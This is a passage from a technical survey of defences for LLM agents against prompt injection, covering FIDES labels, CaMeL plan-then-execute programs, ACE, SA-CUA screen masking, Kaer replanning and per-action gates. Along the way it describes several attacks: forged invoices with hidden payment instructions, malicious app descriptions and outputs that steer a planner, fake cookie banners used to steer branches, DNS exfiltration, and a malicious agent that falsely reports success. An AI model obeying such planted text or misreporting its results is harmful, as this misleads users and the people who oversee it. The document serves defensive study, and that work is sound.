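Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. With these checks alone, an agent that had opened one email from outside could not make any payments for the rest of the run.

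FIDES reduces this problem by hiding results in variables. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares each field's label with the running label. If the field is more restricted, the harness stores it and shows the model only a name, such as `#email_3.body`. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and the harness fills in the contents when the call runs. The untrusted text did not influence the decision to make the call, so the call counts as trusted even though that argument is untrusted. A policy for sending messages can therefore require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

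Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES gives this work to a *quarantined model*, which reads untrusted content but has no tools and returns only restricted output. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which a separate privileged model plans and calls tools. In the invoice task, the planner could use the quarantined model to extract the amount from `#email_3.body`. The answer would go into a new variable whose label joins the labels of everything the quarantined model read. Hidden text in the email might cause that model to write a payment instruction, but the model would have no tool to carry it out.

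In a *data-dependent task*, the next steps depend on untrusted content, so the planner still needs some information from it. For example, whether to make a payment may depend on whether an email is an invoice. The planner specifies the type of answer, and *constrained decoding* enforces that type by preventing the quarantined model from producing any token that does not fit. FIDES ranks the types from least to most information they can hold, starting with yes-or-no answers, then choices from a fixed list, then free text, and includes the type in the label. A policy may let the planner read an untrusted yes or no and then take a consequential action, because a single bit cannot hold an instruction.

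Seip and colleagues object that a single bit can be enough to make the planner take the branch an attacker wants. In the invoice task, a false "yes" to "Is this email an invoice?" can lead to a payment. Restricted answers can also carry much more than one bit. Ten yes-or-no answers about one email allow 1,024 combinations, and an amount below $500 has about 50,000 possible values in whole cents. Restricted types stop an email from adding a new step to the task, but they don't ensure that the answers are true.

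### Testing FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that measures whether tool-using agents finish tasks and resist injected instructions. They used 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and used one fixed attack, in which the planted text names the tools the agent should call. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

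With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES without its checks allowed 21, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the text inside. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent. After manual review, the researchers excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful. These were calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and injections that only changed the wording of an answer, such as one that made the assistant praise a particular destination. The count of zero therefore covers forbidden actions and leaks, but not the agent's conclusions, which Qu and colleagues' condition of Judgment Integrity would protect.

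The checks also stopped agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks (GPT-4o) | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks (GPT-4o) | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
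| FIDES, with checks (GPT-4o) | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary, no checks (o1) | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary, with checks (o1) | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with checks (o1) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The second row shows the effect of over-labelling. Adding checks to an ordinary agent, with no other change, halves the work it completes. Hiding results recovers 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model that used the variables more reliably. With the checks on, as the security guarantee requires, the o1 agent still scores 23 points below an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues call the remaining loss modest, which fits the 6.3-point gap they measured with o1 when the checks were off. Part of the 23-point gap is deliberate, since more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, and many banking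 tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

Both models are now old, and a newer planner might lose less. A more serious limitation is that the labels matched the attacks exactly, so the test doesn't show what happens when a developer mislabels a field. The tested planner also did not use constrained decoding, which the researchers found unnecessary for most of the tasks.

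Another weakness is that the policy for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool checked whether the planner had made the call in a trusted context but ignored the labels on the arguments. The harness would therefore let a planner ask the quarantined model for the account number in a forged invoice and pass the answer to `pay`. The same paper's stricter policy, which also checks the arguments' labels, would refuse the call.

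### Microsoft's implementation

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May as an experimental feature of version 1.3.0 and later. According to the documentation, it works only in Python so far. It has two integrity levels and three confidentiality levels: public, private and "user identity", which covers credentials and personal data.

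A developer can label each item a tool returns or declare one integrity label for the whole tool. The tool-wide label overrides the join of the inputs' labels, which is the exception `lookup_supplier` needs. The developer also marks the tools that must not run in an untrusted context and limits how confidential the data each tool sends can be. By default, the harness hides untrusted results from the main model. If the developer turns this off, one untrusted item taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it. When a call breaks a policy, the harness can block it or ask a person to approve it.

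The announcement and the documentation give different defaults for a tool that the developer forgot to label. Both make its output public, but it is trusted in the announcement and untrusted in the documentation. Untrusted is the safer default against injection, but a public default puts secrets at risk, because the output of an unlabelled tool that reads payroll data could leave through a public channel. Developers should set both values explicitly.

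GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has experimental support, behind a feature flag, for selected tools on GitHub's own server. Microsoft lists finer-grained labels and constrained decoding as future work, so the current release may not do everything in the research paper.

### Raising a label

Some tasks require an agent to act on an untrusted value, such as the amount on an invoice it has to pay. *Endorsement* is a deliberate, checked decision to raise the integrity label of a piece of content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as a controlled exception that lets a system treat selected data as trusted for a defined purpose. The equivalent for secrets is *declassification*, which permits the release of selected confidential data.

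An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might raise a document's label after a prompt-injection classifier finds nothing, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The EchoLeak email got past such a classifier. *APPA* (2026) limits the damage by requiring the designer to declare in advance the highest label that a check may assign, so an unvetted classifier cannot turn arbitrary text into fully trusted data.

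Seip and colleagues apply a stricter principle, *robust endorsement*, under which the value must not influence how it is checked. First, a component that has not seen the value uses only trusted sources to work out what to expect. Ordinary code then compares the value with that expectation and raises the label only if they match. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted. Asking a second model whether a software package is the right one would not qualify, because an attacker could choose a package name that persuades the model to approve it.

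For a known supplier, the expected account number is the one in the company's records. A new supplier has no record, so the company needs another independent source, such as a signed contract or a telephone call. The telephone number must not come from the invoice, or an attacker could supply both the account number and the means of checking it.

Seip and colleagues tested their agent, SA-CUA, on 78 tasks in which the planted value had the same type as the correct one, such as a lookalike email address or a malicious copy of a code repository, so restricting the output type gives no protection. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, the attack succeeded against an undefended agent in at least one of three runs on 43.6% of the tasks, and never succeeded against SA-CUA. SA-CUA completed 50.9% of the tasks and the undefended agent 53.4%.

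The result depends on which sources the designer accepts as references. Seip and colleagues let the agent check repository names against GitHub, even though GitHub hosts content from the public, because many tasks would otherwise be impossible. Some values have no independent source. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only place to check it.

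### Labels in memory and between agents

A label has to outlast the session in which the harness created it. Otherwise, a planted claim that the agent saved to memory would later look like the agent's own knowledge. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* prevents this by marking every file or memory entry that a contaminated model writes and treating it as untrusted when the agent reads it again. A trusted program can still process a marked file without contaminating the model if it does not show the model the contents.

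This rule can fill an agent's memory with untrusted entries, because almost everything the invoice agent learns comes after it has read some email. Storing fields separately would help, since a payment date from the bank could keep a trusted label while a free-text note about the supplier remained untrusted. Each entry should also record its source, so that an investigator who finds a malicious email can trace and delete everything derived from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists the history of memory entries and of data shared between agents among the open problems. It also notes that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything, so a record of what influenced a decision does not show that the decision was justified.

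When one agent delegates to another, the labels must travel with the data. Microsoft's prototype puts them in the metadata fields of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A message can have one label overall and a different one for a single argument. Software that does not support the labels can ignore them and still work. This makes adoption easier, but labels can get lost, so the receiving harness should treat unlabelled data as untrusted. A design can also limit how far a label spreads between parallel parts of a job. In APPA, the branches share a history but each has its own label, so a branch that reads a hostile email does not lower the label of the others.

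*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) spreads information about the agents themselves. The permissions an agent may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*), must be among those it received, *D*, so *E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*. If a detector reports that an agent has read malicious content, the policy decision point can restrict related work by the agents above and below it in the chain while leaving unrelated branches alone. The policy decision point also refuses a request when required information about an agent's state is missing. Khan and Syed support the model with worked examples rather than tests. The model also relies on a detector to report the problem, whereas an integrity label on the content doesn't need one because it depends only on where the content came from.

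### Labelling a computer screen

A *computer-use agent* has no structured tools. It looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, so an application's own buttons and a stranger's message reach it in the same image. SA-CUA divides that image into trusted and untrusted regions. It starts with the whole content area masked and reveals only the parts it can identify as controlled by the site or application. If it fails to recognize a trusted part, that part stays masked, and the agent loses some information but is not exposed to an attack.

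SA-CUA finds the trusted parts using the *accessibility tree*, a structured description of the elements on a screen that screen readers also use. A language model receives the tree for a type of page, with each piece of text replaced by its length, and proposes rules about which elements are trusted. The system discards rules that cover too much or nothing, then checks rules that apply to a whole section of the page against the real text. This check can remove a rule but not add one, so hostile text cannot become trusted through it. During a task, ordinary code applies the stored rules before the planner sees each screenshot.

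Seip and colleagues tested the labelling on 160 screens from 18 websites and 13 desktop applications. They labelled 20,744 visible elements by hand, 8,515 of them as untrusted. They compared SA-CUA with an earlier method, untrusted content masking (UCM), which starts with everything visible and hides what it classifies as untrusted. The table gives the results on the web pages, the only screens that UCM can handle.

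| Method and rule-writing model | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted elements masked |
|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| UCM, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| UCM, GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

SA-CUA also exposed no untrusted free text in the desktop applications. Finding no exposures is encouraging, but elements on the same site tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of sites and applications matters more than the number of elements. Even if the 31 sites and applications were a random sample, finding no failures among them would be compatible with failures on nearly one in ten others.

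The zero also applies only to free text. SA-CUA left visible about 6% to 7% of untrusted elements with a limited format, such as prices and dates. An optional shortcut raises this to about 60% by deliberately revealing such elements, on the reasoning that they cannot express an instruction. That is true of a price, but an attacker could still mislead the agent by changing $48 to $480.

Masking so much trusted content makes the agent less useful. On 99 web tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed about half, while an undefended agent completed about 91%. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times as many when the service could reuse the repeated part of each prompt. SA-CUA protects only integrity, so an agent with a correctly masked screen could still post confidential information in a public forum.

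## What can be decided by reviewing the whole plan first?

FIDES and SA-CUA control what the planner reads while it works. A stricter design makes the planner finish before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. In the invoice task, the model would write out every step from the employee's one-sentence request before the harness opened the inbox.

This design protects the task's *control flow*, meaning which actions run and in what order. It does much less for the *data flow*, meaning which values reach the arguments of those actions. In the ordinary agent loop, the model *M* chooses each action *a* from the user's request *q* and every tool result *o* so far:

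*a*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ).

Anyone who can write one of those results can influence every action after it. If the model plans first, the whole sequence is

(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *M*(*q*),

with no tool result on the right-hand side. An email therefore cannot add, remove or reorder a step, even if the model would have believed every word of it. Planning first also makes *whole-plan review* possible, which means checking the full sequence of intended actions before any of them runs. An agent that picks each call after seeing the last result never has a full sequence to check.

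### The plan-then-execute pattern

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this arrangement *plan-then-execute*. It is one of six patterns they propose, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email. The planner fills in the boss's address before the calendar is read and leaves the body blank until afterward. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the body.

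Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the pattern suits email assistants, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. The plan still needs some flexibility. For example, a request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday doesn't specify who they are or how many messages to send.

Arguments that a plan leaves blank are more dangerous when the tools are powerful. The same researchers describe a file assistant that commits in advance to only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, using only commands in the plan. A plan should therefore fix as many arguments as it can, as well as the tool names. The pattern also gives no protection when the planted text is in the request itself, as when a user pastes in text from a website.

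### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea furthest in CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL's plan is a computer program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026), two later papers that build on it, describe the parts:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that contains all the tool calls and the logic connecting them.
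2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. It stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter attaches metadata to every value, which CaMeL calls *capabilities*. Policies can use it to check where a value came from and who may see it.
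5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function that examines the arguments and their metadata and then allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps protect the control flow. The last two are there because, as *CaMeLoT* explains, isolation alone may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen call.

FIDES also hides untrusted results from its planner. Unlike CaMeL's planner, which writes the plan once and then stops, FIDES's planner chooses one call at a time and can react to any results it is allowed to see.

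*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL kept successful attacks close to zero on the AgentDojo benchmark while still completing a high share of the tasks. Those tasks suit CaMeL, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that its AgentDojo programs averaged 52 lines and five tool calls, and that 79% of their branches depended only on values the planner could work out in advance.

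The policies are harder to get right than the programs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool. It allows a transfer only if the recipient's identity comes solely from the user and the recipient is allowed to see all the payment details. If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the payee's details are in the bill, so the policy blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the recipient is acceptable, but the agent may look up the price on a web page where an attacker has inflated it. The policy puts no integrity requirement on the amount, so it allows the inflated payment. It would also refuse every payment in the invoice task, because the employee never names an account. The company would have to write a policy that accepts accounts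 from its own supplier records.

### The invoice task as a plan

A CaMeL-style planner might turn the employee's request into the program below. The comments mark what the plan fixes and what the emails determine.

```python
emails = read_inbox(received="this month")    # fixed: which mail to read
paid = []
for email in emails:                          # from emails: number of rounds
    invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
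        email.body,
        "Is this a supplier's invoice? Who is it from, and for how much?",
        returns=Invoice)                      # from emails: all three answers
    if invoice.is_invoice and invoice.amount < 500:    # fixed: the limit
        record = lookup_supplier(invoice.supplier)     # from emails: the name
        pay(account=record.account,           # from the company's records
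            amount=invoice.amount)            # from emails
        paid.append((invoice.supplier, invoice.amount))
send_email(to=EMPLOYEE,                       # fixed: the recipient
           body=summarise(paid))              # from emails: names and amounts
```

The forged invoice from the first section fails against this program. Its hidden text can mislead the quarantined model, but the model's answer has no field for an account number, and the program always calls `lookup_supplier` before `pay`. The program also handles each email separately, so one message cannot affect how the model reads another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the same separation for an agent that collects invoices from files. They note that a malicious file could then only get itself counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also do by supplying a real one.

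The attacks on values described earlier, such as inflating an amount or substituting a different genuine supplier, still work because the plan does not specify those values.

The protection also depends on which program the planner writes. Invoices usually print an account number, so a planner could reasonably use the quarantined model to extract it and write `account=invoice.account`. Any invoice sender could then control where the money goes, even though no attacker influenced the planner. A reviewer who reads the program before it runs can find the mistake in that line.

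### ACE and untrustworthy tools

A planner normally reads descriptions of the available tools before it writes a plan. If an outsider wrote one of those descriptions, untrusted text reaches the planner before the agent has read any email. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studies this problem for assistants that run third-party apps. It assumes that an attacker completely controls an installed app, including its description and its output.

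They first attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app in its own isolated environment. Its planner reads the app descriptions and lists the apps that may be useful. A second model then calls them one at a time and reads their output. In the test, a user wanted to compare fares from two transport apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app's description included an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner followed it. In another attack, the app's output included a claim that criminals were using all fare calculators, so the assistant stopped without returning a fare. In a third, the output made the assistant report an inflated price for the competitor. Although the apps were isolated from each other, the central models still read text from all of them.

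ACE (short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute) divides the work into three phases:

- **Abstract plan.** A model that sees only the user's request, and perhaps some trusted background, invents the tools it would like to have, such as a "file reader" and an "email sender". It writes a program using them in a restricted form of Python. The restrictions on loops make the program easier to analyse.
- **Concrete plan.** Another model matches each imagined tool to an installed app. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description cannot argue against another app. Ordinary software then checks the complete plan against rules about where data may go.
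- **Execution.** Each app runs in its own container with only the permissions it needs, and the harness checks that its output has the expected type.

The check in the second phase is a form of *static analysis*, which examines a program without running it. In one example, a plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app. The bank details are labeled "financial", but the email app is cleared only for "personal" data. The checker follows the variable from one call to the next and rejects the plan before any app receives the data. The same method could find `account=invoice.account` in the invoice program.

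ACE stopped all three attacks. When the malicious fare app returned a sentence instead of a number, the user saw a type error for that app and the correct fare from the other app. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection cases, ACE never ran the attacker's app. It ran the right app in 84% of cases with GPT-4o but only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. InjecAgent's apps are trivial simulations, so these figures do not measure whether the answers were correct. On a LangChain benchmark that checks the final result, ACE with GPT-4o completed 80% to 100% of tasks, depending on their type. Matching becomes expensive as the number of apps grows, because a model has to compare every imagined tool with every plausible app. With GPT-4o, a request cost about one cent for one tool and 55 cents for 26.

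A malicious app can still be selected for the plan by claiming to do what the plan needs. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, ACE called an attacker's app three times. Li, Mallick and colleagues do not count these as security failures, because the app's description suited the task and the injection played no part. That is fair for an injection test, but a company would still be sending data to an attacker's software. ACE limits what such an app can receive and do, but the company still has to decide which apps to install.

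### Branching plans for computer use

Foerster and colleagues applied planning first to an agent that operates a screen, although the approach seems a poor fit because what the screen will show is not known in advance. Their planner has no access to the screen and writes a program with branches for expected situations. At each step, the program calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then takes the corresponding branch.

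These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and any one run left about half of the program unused. The quality of the planner mattered more than the quality of the model that looked at the screen. When the researchers compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12.

The researchers tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed. It counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that somebody can pick out the successful one. On the first attempt, the method completed 28% of these tasks. The researchers also report that the method raised the score of a small open model, UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks, but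 the higher figure allows three attempts. With one attempt, the score is about 22%, slightly below that of the undefended agent.

Seip and colleagues obtained much worse results when they ran the same fixed-plan system as a baseline for SA-CUA. It completed 8.3% of 36 OSWorld tasks, against 58.3% for an undefended agent. On another 65 tasks, an injection was disguised as a necessary step, such as installing a package. With Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, the fixed-plan system completed 18.5% of these, SA-CUA 86.2% and the undefended agent 95.4%. No attack succeeded against either defence. Seip and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, in their own set-up and on a small part of OSWorld, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere. But both teams found that an agent is much less capable when its planner cannot see the screen.

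A false answer from the quarantined model can still send the program down the branch an attacker wants, a weakness that Seip and colleagues see in yes-or-no answers. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Browsing plans usually include a step for closing cookie banners, so they put a fake one inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught the fake in one advertising format but missed it in another. Other models asked to confirm what was on the screen either missed fake banners or raised too many false alarms.

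These tests left out CaMeL's policies on values, because the policies would receive only a click's coordinates, not what is being clicked. The tests therefore show the design in its weakest form. Branch steering also becomes harder as the attacker's goal becomes more specific. An attacker can get a cookie banner closed with one false observation, but may need several that fit the particular plan to misdirect a bank transfer.

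### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

In a data-dependent task, even a perfect planner starts without some of the information it needs. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent fetching last week's sales from a billing service. The agent calls the address it knows, and the service replies that the address no longer exists. A useful agent would read the current documentation and switch to the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. In debugging, almost every step depends on the last error message. The invoice program has a similar gap when `lookup_supplier` finds no record, because the employee's request doesn't cover new suppliers.

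AgentDojo, the usual benchmark, contains few such tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues count 6 out of 97 that need planning during execution, so a defence can score well there just by holding the agent to its first plan. This seems to conflict with Costa and colleagues' finding that more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, but the two teams probably use different definitions. For example, a request to pay a bill stored in a file always takes the same two calls, so it needs no replanning, but the payee still comes from the file.

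Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to fill the gap. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and average about seven steps. Each requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. The table compares CaMeL with Progent and DRIFT, two defences that adjust their restrictions during the task. "Completed" is the percentage of tasks the agent finished when no attack was present, and "attacked" is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

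| Defence | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: attacked | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |

CaMeL completed no tasks on this benchmark with any of the four models for which the paper gives detailed results, so its perfect security score there means little. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for long but predictable tasks. Better planning and coding help less with AgentDyn's tasks, where the missing information is in a message that the planner is not allowed to read.

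The benchmark exaggerates the problem in two ways. Its designers chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete, so the zero result does not show how often such tasks arise in practice, and there seems to be no good estimate of that. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed the obvious fallback when a plan fails.

### Replanning without letting the attacker plan

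Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans. The difficulty is that the reason for a change usually comes from untrusted content. Existing designs differ mainly in how much of that content reaches the planner:

| What the planner learns when a step fails | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | CaMeL | Make the task fail |
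| Nothing, but the plan already has alternatives | Foerster and colleagues' branching plans | Choose among the alternatives |
| The full, unfiltered result | Progent's updates to its rules | Argue for a new rule |
| The result after a model has removed suspicious text | DRIFT | Write text that gets past the filter |
| One code from a fixed list | Kaer | Choose a code, and with it a set of permitted repairs |

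Writing more alternatives into the plan in advance works for a few common failures, such as a missing record, but nobody can list every error a debugging session might produce. A plan that allowed for everything would also restrict the agent very little. The planner could instead read the full result, but the agent would then be back in the ordinary loop.

Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, look for a middle course in systems where a central orchestrator gives subtasks to specialised agents, any of which they assume may be malicious. An agent that fails must choose a reason from a fixed list and cannot add any text. The planner receives the reason with a list of permitted repairs and uses those repairs to build a new plan without changing completed steps. Ordinary software checks the new plan against the same policies as the first.

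In the invoice task, the code might be "supplier not found", and the only two repairs available might be to skip the invoice or ask the employee. A planted email could still trigger the code by naming an unknown supplier, but it could not change the wording of the question to the employee or add another repair.

The researchers tested Kaer on their own benchmark, Cintra, whose attacks target replanning. The table gives the results for two recent OpenAI models. Magentic-One has no defence, and ControlValve allows replanning only within limits set at the start.

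| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks blocked | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | – | – |

Most of the attacks that got through relied on false output rather than the replanning channel. A malicious agent claimed to have succeeded, and Kaer, which does not verify output, passed on the false result. When the researchers added a model to check each output, the share of blocked attacks rose from about 87% to 96.8%. That model has to read untrusted text, so it brings back some of the exposure that the fixed list removed. The results support restricting what the planner learns, but the defence's designers also wrote the benchmark.

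Xiang and colleagues propose two other ways to let information through. In one, a model judges a proposed change to the plan using only a structured record of the change, not the text that prompted it. In the other, a model writes a small checking program before the agent reads a page. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, for example, the program accepts only a number from the correct table cell. Both ideas follow the principle of keeping raw text away from decisions, but the paper does not test them.

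### Who should review the plan?

A rule checker is the most predictable way to review a plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking a plan against fixed policies and then preventing changes to it. *CaMeLoT* checks CaMeL's programs in advance using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the invoice program, useful rules would require that the account in every call to `pay` comes from `lookup_supplier` and that the summary goes only to the employee. A checker can prove from the program text that both rules hold. It cannot check whether an amount is right, because the amount does not exist yet. *CaMeLoT* notes that some facts become available only when a tool runs.

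Rules also miss problems that depend on meaning. Xiang and colleagues point out that when the billing agent proposes a new address, a checker that looks only at form cannot tell whether it is the same service or a risky new source of data. They propose having a second model approve each plan and its policy, and refer unclear cases to a person. A model is safest in this role before the task starts, when it can judge the request and the plan without reading any emails. It may still miss the same problems as the planner, particularly if both are the same model, and a tool description that misled one could mislead the other.

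Only a human reviewer knows what the request meant. The employee may have wanted the $500 limit to apply to the month's total rather than each invoice, and no checker can determine that from the sentence. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking such questions at the start so that the agent interrupts less often later. Approving a whole plan once is also less tiring than approving many single actions.

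There is little evidence on how well people review an agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people working with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, which participants could edit, and then turned each step into a specific action, which they could approve or change. The study examined trust and how well the person and the agent performed together. It did not test whether people notice a step planted by an attacker, and there seems to be no published figure for that. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's study of permission requests, in which few testers refused a dangerous command, but they saw one command at a time, in the middle of a coding task.

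The form of the plan probably matters a great deal. An employee could follow a plain-language version of the invoice program, but few people would read 213 lines of code with 40 branches. Someone has to condense a plan of that size, and if a model writes the summary, the employee approves the summary rather than the program that will run. Ordinary software could instead extract the important facts from the program: which tools can change something, where each recipient and account number comes from, and which limits apply. For the invoice task, these facts would fit in a few lines, one of which would show `account=invoice.account` as "account number: taken from the email".

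## Where should each action be checked, and who or what should decide?

A reviewer who approves the invoice plan can see that each account number will come from a supplier's record, but can't see which account will be paid or how much. A *per-action gate* checks one proposed action, with its arguments, immediately before it runs. In NIST's terms, the gate is the policy enforcement point, and whatever it consults is the policy decision point.

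The principle behind checking each action is *complete mediation*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system must check every access to every object for authority. Designers should be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The system also needs a "foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". A harness can reliably identify the program making a request, but not the text that prompted it.

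### Every way out

An *exit point* is any route by which an agent can send data out or change something outside itself. Payments and messages are the obvious ones, but an agent usually has many more:

| Exit point | How data or influence leaves |
|---|---|
| Payment, order or message | The tool does it directly |
| Fetched web address | The owner of the server receives everything written in the address |
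| Image in an answer | The user's browser requests the image, as in EchoLeak |
| Search query | The search provider receives the text of the query |
| DNS lookup | The owner of a domain sees the names that computers look up under it |
| Memory write | Planted text reaches later sessions |
| Shared file or calendar | Other people and programs read it |
| Call to another agent | The other agent has exit points of its own |

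DNS lookups, which translate names such as `example.com` into network addresses, are an easily overlooked way for an agent to leak data. If an agent looks up `k7f2.attacker.example`, the request normally travels to a server that the attacker runs, and `k7f2` can be a piece of a password. A firewall that blocks the connection after the lookup doesn't prevent this leak.

Several of these exits look like read operations. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) divides tools into retrieval and action tools, and its gate checks only the action tools. If a developer lists web fetching as retrieval, a URL containing a secret will pass unchecked. Other exits involve no tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) checks every tool call but not text that the application displays directly, so it would have missed EchoLeak's image.

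A tool that runs shell commands can send data out in many ways. The gate can check a command such as `python report.py`, but not the connections that the script opens, so the company also needs limits on the network and on the machine where the script runs.

Restricting one tool may also shift attacks to another. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) restricted the command-running tool in one deployment, and the number of attack sequences that succeeded through a reading tool then rose from three to eight. They did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase suggests a risk but does not measure how often such shifts occur.

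The harness must also let the gate block calls. Zhang and colleagues connected their gate, AGATE, to three agent harnesses. In DeepSeek Harness it could stop a call, but in OpenCode the connection they tested could only record what it found, which may help a later investigation but would not stop a payment.

### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

A gate is useful only if the agent can't go around it. If the invoice agent holds the key to the payment service, any code it writes can call the service directly. Planted text may also cause the model to reveal the key. It is safer for the gate to hold the key and for the payment service to accept requests only from the gate.

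Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes this further with the *courier pattern*. The agent plans freely but has no authority to carry out a high-risk action. It collects evidence and delivers it to a hub, which decides:

1. The agent declares the action it wants. The hub returns a random identifier for this one request and a list of the facts that someone must confirm.
2. The agent asks a separate, authoritative service about each fact. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
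3. The agent hands the signed answers to the hub. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that no answer is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the confirmed facts. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or issues a narrow permission for it. It records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

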